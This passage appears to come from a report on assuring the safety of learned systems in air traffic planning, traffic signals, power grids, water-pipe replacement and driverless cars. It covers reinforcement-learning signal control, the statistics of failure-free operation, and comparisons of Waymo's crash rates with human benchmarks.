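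Like Britain's flight-planning failure in 2023, this failure came from a systematic fault in conventional technology and involved no learned component. It spread through an overloaded network on which 17 of the 22 centres depended, so having many centres gave little protection. Because the fault might have recurred elsewhere, the FAA switched off the function responsible on more than 60 other routers of the same make.

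Such failures are so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate. PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026) describes this as the second nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first was in January 2023, when the system that sends notices to pilots failed. Two stops in 25 years average out to about one every twelve years, but both happened within the last four years.

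A fair assessment of SMART would therefore compare it with the conventional planning it supplements, which can also fail badly. Engineers know a good deal about how routers fail, and a network operator can often isolate a bad one within hours. But a planning model that overestimates how many aircraft a region can handle during an unusual storm may not trigger any alarm.

### How a traffic light can learn

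Road signals are a simpler case because machines have controlled most of them for decades. Many run on a fixed timetable, and others follow rules that lengthen a green light while vehicles keep arriving. Researchers have spent years trying to replace the rules with *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns from the results of its own actions.

The method has three parts. The *state* is the information the controller has at a given moment, such as the queue on each approach, which stream has a green light and how long it has been green. The *action* is the controller's choice, such as keeping the present lights or moving to the next phase. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, often minus the number of waiting vehicles, so shorter queues score higher. During training the controller tries actions and learns to estimate the total future reward, usually written *Q*, of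 each action in each state.

A common rule, Q-learning, updates the estimate after every step:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the controller estimates −60 for keeping the lights as they are and −45 for changing them. It changes them, 11 vehicles are still waiting at the next step, so the reward is −11, and the best estimate from there is −40. With γ at 0.9, the new target for the estimate is −11 + 0.9 × (−40) = −47. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from −45 to −47, which makes it −45.2. After enough steps, often millions, the controller tends to choose actions that keep queues short over the next few minutes, not only the next few seconds. When there are too many states to list, a neural network supplies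 the estimates.

The reward determines what the controller learns to optimize. If it counts only vehicles, the controller does not learn to serve pedestrians. If it is based on queue length, one car on a side road adds only one to the total, so the controller may leave it waiting for a long time while traffic flows on the main road. Danger is even harder to include, because traffic simulators usually model drivers who obey the lights and avoid collisions. A controller trained in such a simulator gets no experience of drivers who run a red light because they have waited four minutes.

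*IntelliLight* (2018), by Hua Wei and colleagues, is a typical research system. Its controller decided whether to keep or change the current lights, and its reward combined queue length, delay, waiting time and other measures. The researchers used traffic data from cameras in Jinan, China, but tested the controller in simulation. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2021), Arthur Müller and colleagues observed that most work in the field used simplified simulations. They built a more realistic simulation of Lemgo, Germany, and placed a conventional logic unit between the learned controller and the lights. The unit enforces the legal and safety requirements regardless of the controller's output.

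A learned controller has also run real junctions in Greater Manchester, where the British company Vivacity Labs began a trial with the region's transport authority around 2020. In the terms used earlier, the controller acted, since nobody can approve each change of lights. *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control under Real-World Limitations*, a related 2020 simulation study by Alvaro Cabrejas-Egea and colleagues, modelled a Greater Manchester junction with realistic sensors and minimum gaps between conflicting greens. It found that rewarding higher average speed produced the shortest waits. The study provides useful evidence about delay but does not measure the risk of a crash.

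The "smart" signal system Surtrac calculates a schedule for the vehicles it detects, without using a strategy learned from data. Carnegie Mellon University researchers first tried it at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012, and the pilot cut average travel times by about a quarter. Google's Green Light uses AI and driving data from Google Maps to suggest new signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In October 2023 Google reported that Green Light was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities and had the potential to cut stops by up to 30%, a figure that describes the best result rather than the usual one.

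Traffic signals have a large advantage over air traffic planning because their most dangerous output, green lights for crossing streams, is easy to define and can be blocked with conventional equipment. American signal cabinets normally contain a separate monitor that sets the lights flashing if it detects conflicting greens. With this monitor in place, a learned controller can still cause long queues or frustrate drivers into taking risks, but it should not be able to cause the worst hazard on its own.

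### Power and water

Grid operators must match supply with demand from minute to minute, and wind makes supply hard to predict. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began applying a neural network to 700 megawatts of wind power in the central United States. The network predicted output 36 hours ahead from weather forecasts and past turbine data. The system recommended how much electricity to promise the grid for each hour of the next day, but it did not operate the grid.

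In February 2019, Google reported that machine-learning forecasts, already in use, had raised the value of the wind energy by roughly 20% compared with promising no deliveries for particular hours. A financial average can hide a few very bad days. If the forecast for 700 megawatts were 30% too high, the shortfall would be 210 megawatts, which a large grid can normally cover from reserve. If wind farms totalling 20,000 megawatts relied on the same model and it made the same error for all of them, the shortfall would be 6,000 megawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. An advisory model that is harmless at one company could therefore become a common cause of failure once many companies use it.

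Learned systems that operate a grid themselves are further from practical use. The French transmission operator RTE has run a series of competitions, called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which software agents try to keep a simulated grid from blacking out. The simulations let researchers study overloaded and broken lines without endangering anyone's supply, but success in a simulation is not evidence that an agent would operate a real grid safely.

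In Flint, Michigan, a learned model helped to find lead water pipes. After lead contaminated the drinking water, the authorities had to replace the lead pipes leading to thousands of homes, but the city's records did not reliably show which homes had them. Jacob Abernethy and colleagues built a model that estimated the probability for each home, and its estimates improved as crews dug. Officials chose where to send the crews, using the estimates as advice. *ActiveRemediation* (2018), the main paper on the project, appeared while the replacement programme was under way, so evidence about the model accumulated while it was in use.

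In 2017 most excavations found pipes that needed replacing. The city then stopped following the model, and a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* put the success rate for 2018 at about 15%. Ignoring the model was an expensive mistake by that measure, but the success rate counts only the homes where crews dig. If the model rated 10,000 homes as safe and was right about 99% of them, a hundred families would still be drinking water from lead pipes, and they would be the last to find out. Officials could reasonably use the model to decide which homes to check first, provided that they did not also use it to decide which homes to never check.

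### When advice becomes critical

An advisory system can become safety-critical without any change to its software if people come to depend on it enough. The FAA has a good case that SMART is not safety-critical at present. There is usually time to correct a bad plan made hours ahead. Controllers watch the aircraft on displays that SMART does not feed, and they can slow or hold traffic if a region fills up. Most planning errors should therefore lead to delays.

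That protection could weaken. If SMART overestimated how many aircraft a region could take in a storm, a flow manager with an independent estimate would probably notice. But research on complacency and fading skills suggests that managers would check less often and less carefully after months of good forecasts. The new platform is also meant to bring all the critical data together. Staff would no longer have to consult many screens, but they might also lose the discrepancies between screens that used to reveal mistakes. The command centre, the airlines and the controllers could then all be using the same wrong information.

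Traffic growth may also make staff dependent on SMART. The FAA wants the tool to create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. If traffic expands to fill that capacity, staff may no longer be able to plan it by hand when the tool is down. British staff faced that problem when their flight-planning software stopped in 2023. With traffic at that level, a SMART outage would first cause delays, and it would threaten safety if more aircraft were already in the air than controllers could comfortably handle.

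All this is inference, since no published study shows that reliance has made SMART safety-critical, and SMART has been in national use for less than a month. But its role is already widening. In November, Bedford said that a new component of SMART had helped the FAA monitor a test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket (Daleo 2026, *Bedford*). Monitoring a rocket in flight leaves much less time to correct an error than planning the next day's departures.

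The FAA could check whether staff are becoming dependent on SMART by recording how often they reject its recommendations and having them plan some shifts without it. If rejections fell towards zero but the recommendations were no more accurate than before, the most likely explanation would be that staff had stopped checking them.

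## How much operation without failure would show that a system is safe?

Every learned system in service builds up a record of miles, hours or decisions without a severe failure, and statisticians can calculate how much evidence of safety that record provides. In the region with 1,000 signal controllers, a dangerous error occurs about once every three years. The controllers would have to run for more than nine years without one before an engineer could claim, with 95% confidence, that dangerous errors occur no more than once every three years on average.

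### The rule of three

Suppose failures occur independently and at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The number of failures in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no failures is

P(no failures) = e^(−λn)

If λ is high, a clean record over many miles would be an unlikely stroke of luck. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of such luck is exactly 5%. Solving e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = 2.996, so

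upper bound on λ ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, a thousand hours without failure support a claim of at most three failures per thousand hours. To demonstrate a given average time between failures, a system must therefore run without failure for three times that long.

The 95% means that a system whose failure rate was exactly at the bound would fail at least once in 95% of such tests, and a worse system would fail in more of them. It is not the probability that the tested system is good enough.

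*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. There were 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013, so a driverless car would need to go about 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had passed 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, though with more than one version of its software.

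A car that never kills anyone is the easiest case to test. Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so a test must estimate their rate, which takes much longer. The uncertainty in a rate based on *x* deaths is roughly 1.96/√x of its value, so an estimate within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing an improvement over human drivers is even harder. If a car really is 20% safer, a test of 5 billion miles has only an even chance of showing a statistically significant improvement, and an 80% chance requires 11 billion miles.

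| Miles needed, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no worse than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate the rate within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Reducing the improvement to be shown to only 5% increases the driving needed for deaths to 215 billion miles. This makes it hard to apply the policy of allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are slightly safer than human drivers, because small differences are the hardest to detect.

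A commercial fleet can reach the figures in the right-hand columns, but counting its crashes may not show how many deaths to expect. Human drivers have about 170 police-reported crashes for each fatal one, and a machine's ratio could be different. A car could have few minor crashes because it never gets distracted, and still fail badly in the rare situations that its training data did not cover.

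The human crash rate used as a benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that the true rate is about 382 crashes per 100 million miles, twice the reported 190. Human driving also becomes safer over time, which raises the number of miles needed. At the 1994 rate of 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, 173 million miles without a death would have been enough to show that a car was as safe as human drivers. At the rate of 0.99 estimated for early 2026, it would take about 303 million.

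### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need 342 years. A target this strict is still reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems.

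In the same year, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined the ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and concluded that none worked. They began with the most direct test, which is to run copies of a system until one fails. If the system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with a single copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

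Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up first and later ones take longer to find and matter less. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the accumulated test time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

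Car developers can extrapolate a similar trend, the falling number of times that test drivers take over from the machine. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, consider this trend useful for planning tests but not for claims about safety. The number can fall without any improvement in the car's driving, because drivers who trust the automation too much supervise it less carefully (automation complacency).

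Redundancy could make system failures much rarer, but the calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently, which is as hard to test as the target itself. Suppose three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each program fails independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is roughly one system failure in 90 million hours. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Independent failures would coincide about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually coincided once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely include no coincident failure.

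In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. For the same reason, two neural networks trained to detect pedestrians may both fail in fog, even if different companies built them.

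Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that testing may be feasible for a system that runs slowly in service but can be run quickly in tests. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from a million years to 16 months. A tool that forecasts tomorrow's wind power might qualify, but a car's vision system, which processes many images a second, does not. Even then, the testers need realistic inputs and a reliable way to recognise a wrong answer. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the main doubt had moved from the length of the tests to their trustworthiness. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that it set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the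 limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

### Starting from what is already known

The rule of three uses only the operating record. Engineers usually know more, such as how the system was built and how similar ones have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them include this knowledge. They express their pre-test beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, the *prior*, then update it with the test results to get a new distribution, the *posterior*.

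Littlewood and Strigini first asked what follows if the engineers claim to know nothing. They gave every possible rate λ the same prior weight. After t₀ hours without failure, the posterior density of λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance of surviving another *t* hours, one averages e^(−λt) over that distribution:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for any length of time without a severe failure has only an even chance of running that long again without one. Ninety days without a severe failure give an even chance of 90 more, and a 2% chance of ten more years. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without a severe failure, the system must already have run for a billion hours without one.

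That prior is unrealistically gloomy, as Littlewood and Strigini admit, since it treats a failure every second as no less plausible than a failure every century. They therefore also worked with a more flexible family, the gamma distributions, each of which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Holding such a prior is much like having already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. After *x* failures in another t₀ hours, the updated distribution has parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + t₀, so

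expected failure rate = (a + x)/(b + t₀)

With a prior of one failure in 10,000 hours, another 10,000 hours without failure halve the expected rate to one failure in 20,000 hours. If one failure occurs in that time, the expected rate stays at one in 10,000 hours.

Updating a prior with test results does not make up for a shortage of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that must have an even chance of surviving a million hours and has been tested for 1,000 hours without failure. One prior that leads to the required conclusion already gives the system a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises that only to 50%, so almost all of the confidence in the claim has to be there before the test.

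A developer's past successes give only limited support for believing that its next system will be acceptable. If a method has produced an acceptable system in all *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight projects.

### Assuming the worst that fits the beliefs

A complete prior can also require beliefs that an engineer can't justify. The engineer may have good grounds for saying "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this level", but not for specifying the rest of the distribution. With few or no failures in the data, the conclusion can depend heavily on the parts that the engineer made up. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessors state only the few beliefs they can defend, then use the prior that leads to the least favourable conclusion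 among all those consistent with these beliefs.

In the main example, a company tries to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so its goal ε is 0.0109 deaths per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessors have confidence θ that the car meets this goal. They want to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver, meaning that its death rate *p* is no more than 1.09 per 100 million miles.

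For a clean record, the worst prior has just two points. It places the probability θ exactly at the goal, because a better car would make the clean record easier to explain. It places the rest just above the human rate, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* miles without a death, the assessors' confidence in the claim is at least

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

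Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(p − ε). If θ is 90%, the logarithm is 0.747 and *n* is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If θ is 10%, *n* is 476 million miles. The table adds two more values of θ and the distances the same theorem requires if one death occurs.

| Confidence before testing that the car meets its goal | Miles needed without a death | Miles needed with one death |
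|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 2.0 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.8 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.5 billion |

The reduction in required miles comes entirely from the prior. Assessors with a prior of 95% need no road test, while those with a prior of 50% need almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated. A prior such as 90% therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car can have a simple, separate safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They would base the prior on how often similarly verified systems later proved sound. Under the formula for past successes, a 90% prior would need eight comparable cars, all with good outcomes. No developer has eight earlier cars that reached one death in 9 billion miles, so a prior this strong would have to rest on the subsystem's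 history in other industries.

The right-hand column shows how a single death affects the mileage required. Ordinary statistics would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The conservative method raises it from 69 million to 1.6 billion, because it allows for the possibility that a car which meets its goal is nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would practically never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car misses its goal. The increase would be smaller if the assessors could justify a less extreme figure for the best achievable car.

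Even if no failures occur, no amount of driving will support a claim stricter than the goal ε, because the assessors stated no belief about anything better. Zhao and colleagues show that the assessment will also err towards optimism if it uses the worst-case prior for one measure of safety to calculate a different one.

### Building confidence in stages

Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues propose claiming only that an autonomous car will probably complete its next limited stage of operation without failure. This doesn't require proof at the start that the car will be safe for billions of miles. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises this approach, called *confidence bootstrapping*, as tying each stage of deployment to a conservative lower bound on the chance of no failure over a finite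 period ahead. Safe operation in one stage then tightens the prediction for the next.

A small calculation shows why this can work. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a car will practically never cause a death, and know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong. Before any driving, they can promise only a 90% chance of a safe first stage. After *n* clean miles, the chance that the next *m* miles will also be clean is

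(0.9 + 0.1e^(−λ(n+m))) / (0.9 + 0.1e^(−λn))

where λ is the unknown rate of a bad car. A very dangerous car would probably have failed already, and a slightly dangerous one will probably survive the next stage too. The worst case lies in between, and even there the chance of repeating the clean record is 97.4%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. If the next stage is only a tenth as long as the record so far, the chance is at least 99.6%.

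If the next stage is twenty times as long, however, the guarantee drops to 91.7%, hardly better than at the start. A short trial in a few places therefore adds little assurance for a sudden national launch. For example, SMART's national expansion after 50 days would need other evidence to support it.

Staging makes it likely that a really dangerous car will be identified while the fleet is small, but it does not reduce the 10% chance that the car is bad. The calculation also treats good cars as almost perfect, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that driving software that relies on machine learning cannot be expected to be fault-free. If "practically never" means one death in 9 billion miles, the difference from never is negligible for the first few million miles but matters once a fleet drives billions.

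### When the record goes out of date

All these calculations assume that the next mile resembles the previous ones. Developers break that assumption whenever they change the software. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and receives an update every six weeks. Each version then drives 12 million miles, which by the rule of three supports a claim of at most 25 deaths per 100 million miles, 23 times the human rate. Adding up the miles of all versions supports a much lower figure, but only if the updates did not make the car more dangerous.

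Zhao and colleagues calculated how many failure-free miles a new version of a self-driving car needs when assessors are not certain that it is at least as safe as the old one. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles needed for the human-level claim. If the assessors are certain that the new version is at least as safe, the claim carries over and the new version needs no further miles. If they are 99% confident, it needs another 19 million. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessors had a strong prior belief about the old design, but believe only that the new one is probably no worse. The same figures apply to a car that moves to a new city.

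A longer record for the old version can even weaken the case for the new one. If the old version runs for billions of miles without a death, the assessors may suspect that it is exceptionally good, which would make the new version more likely to fall short of it.

Miles driven before a vehicle's learned parts were retrained still provide some evidence of safety if its separate safety subsystem stays the same. But a retrained network makes different mistakes, and the subsystem may not catch the new ones as well. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the redesign after a fatal crash could make the earlier data obsolete. The company would then lose much of its evidence when the public most wants to see it.

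The surroundings can also change while the software stays the same, for example when a city builds cycle lanes or electric scooters become popular. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such changes during operation. A monitor measures how far incoming camera images differ from the training images and passes the result to a Bayesian network, a model of how several uncertain conditions jointly affect safety. If the images look unfamiliar, the estimated risk rises and the vehicle can switch to simpler control. The method was demonstrated only on simulated vehicles driving in a convoy and reading traffic signs, so its value on real roads is still uncertain. It can warn that earlier evidence may no longer apply, but it does not provide new evidence about severe failures.

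### Failures that come together

The Poisson model also assumes that failures are independent, but failures caused by systematic faults are not. If dangerous errors are independent, the signal controllers' nine and a half years without one support a claim of at most one error every 3.2 years. If errors come in bursts of 100, the claim becomes at most one burst every 3.2 years, which allows 100 times as many errors. The record is the same in both cases, so the engineers need other evidence about clustering, such as an analysis of shared causes.

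*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases where assessors doubt that successive miles are independent. Assessors need more testing when there are more failures, and more still when the failures are consecutive, because a run of failures suggests that they share a cause.

For some hazards, safety evidence has to be counted in events rather than miles. A city-wide power cut puts out the traffic lights for every driverless car in the city at once. If a fleet has come through three power cuts without serious harm, that counts as three events, however many thousands of cars were on the road. The 95% upper bound on the chance of serious harm in the next one is 63%. A larger fleet accumulates miles faster, but it encounters power cuts, blizzards or major evacuations more often only if it spreads to more cities.

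### Evidence for each situation

A total number of miles also doesn't show the conditions in which they were driven. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method for learned components, divides the operating domain into situations such as "rain at night" and keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each. It can combine test data with field data, including data from *shadow mode*, in which a component processes real inputs but has no influence on the vehicle. If the system puts the probability of rain at 80%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in the rain and 0.2 of a failure in the dry.

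Herd and colleagues tried the method on a neural network that finds people and vehicles in road images. The method in effect adds one success and one failure to the observed results for each situation, so its estimate is close to the observed success rate but more cautious when there are few cases.

| Situation | People in the images | People detected | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
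| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure is practically the same as the one for clear days, so the trouble in fog can't be seen from it. The fog estimate is weak because it comes from only 22 people, some of whom may appear in the same picture. But developers can use it to decide in which conditions to collect more data, or not to let the car drive until they have. The method depends on identifying the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day data as fog, the fog estimate became too optimistic, and even a small amount of mislabelled data had a visible effect.

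Separate estimates for each situation could also help when a fleet moves to a new city. If the new city has twice as much fog, engineers can double the weight of the fog estimate instead of discarding the whole record, provided that the network performs equally well in both cities' fog. However, dividing the record leaves less evidence for each estimate. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, many of which a fleet may hardly ever encounter. Engineers would also need further evidence to estimate deaths from detection rates, because a car that misses a person in one image may detect them in the next and avoid a crash.

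Near misses could supply some of the evidence, although neither CUBICS nor the convoy monitor uses them. Suppose a car comes dangerously close to a pedestrian once in 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these encounters ends in a death. That is one death per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. Ten million miles would probably produce no deaths but around 100 near misses, enough to estimate their frequency within 20%.

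The ratio of 1 in 1,000 is the weak point. Safety analysts could take it from human drivers, who usually see the danger late and brake hard. A network that does not detect a pedestrian will not brake at all, so its worst failures may produce few near misses before the first death. Measuring the ratio to within 20% for the car itself would take about 96 deaths, as many as measuring its death rate directly.

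## What do the crash records of driverless cars show?

Waymo's robotaxis have the longest public crash record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. RAND's simplest test requires 275 million miles without a death. The cars had driven almost that far, but at least two people had died in crashes involving them. The record shows that the cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but it is still too short to show the same for deaths.

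### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. For each area, it multiplies a human crash rate by the miles its cars drove there to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have over the same distance. Its latest figures, released in September 2026 and covered that month in Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, show 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Waymo counts every such crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault.

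The first of these figures is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, which implies about 58 expected and three observed, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. The reduction was 92% in Waymo's March 2026 update, after 170 million miles, and 94% in the June update, after 220 million. The latest improvement came from a rise in the expected number, from about 50 in June to about 58 in September, while the observed number stayed at three.

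The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others:

| Type of crash with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and only a handful involved a possible mistake by the Waymo, usually stopping in a bad place. The descriptions come from Waymo's own crash reports, and the other drivers might describe some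 of the crashes differently.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Counting a robotaxi's crashes is easier than estimating how many a human driver would have had. To estimate the human figure, Waymo starts from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It limits the comparison to passenger vehicles and excludes freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts only its own cars and miles, so the matching human figure is one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi with the lower figure makes it look about 1.7 times as dangerous as it is.

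The next step is to adjust for where the cars drive. If human drivers in a city have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, they average three. If they drove three quarters of their miles downtown, as a robotaxi might, they would average five. A robotaxi with that mix of streets and two crashes per million miles has a crash rate 33% lower than the city average, but 60% lower than that of human drivers on the same mix. Waymo makes this adjustment with a fine grid of map cells. It cannot adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage data are annual averages.

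Finally, human drivers do not report all their crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for these. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers slightly.

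Waymo researchers published this method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* that covers the first 56.7 million driverless miles. Peer reviewers checked the method but not the later figures on Waymo's website. Outsiders can recalculate those figures because Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it matched to federal reports.

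### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), addresses the reporting problem by removing minor incidents from the robotaxis' total rather than adding unreported crashes to the human total. American insurers fund the IIHS.

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles to the agency. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Teoh and colleagues took 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and reduced them to 977 separate incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, and two with missing descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person in an ordinary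 car would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
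| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes, too few to show whether Waymo's crash rate there is higher or lower than the human rate. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate. One crash fewer would have changed the result from 3% higher to 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own comparison for the city shows 84% fewer injury crashes.

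The overall result is much more precise, with an interval from 60% to 75% below the human rate, but it depends on the researchers' judgement about which incidents to leave out. Driverless Waymos had 372 incidents in the final sample, and the researchers left out 308 of them. At the human rate there would have been 203 police-reported crashes over the same distance, so counting every incident would have put Waymo's rate 83% above the human one. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers had been wrong to leave out at least 139 of the 308. Among all companies' rejected incidents, 16% had some record of police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's would still leave its rate 44% below the human one.

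In San Francisco the comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, more than five times as high, because it gives more weight to the dense districts where the robotaxis drive and includes unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer of the two. But Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below even the lower benchmark, although that comparison is harsh on Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that nobody reported to the police.

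Insurance claims are a third measure, and they do not depend on police reports. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with human drivers' claims. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. Claims also come closer than crash counts to measuring fault, because people mainly claim against the party they hold responsible.

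The injury result is again based on few claims, two against about 26 expected, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 72% to 99%. The insurance industry wants more evidence before it changes its prices. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' association NAMIC is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs. The Swiss Re study provisionally answers the question of frequency, but it helps less with severity, since two claims cannot show how large a rare, very expensive claim might be.

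### From injuries to deaths

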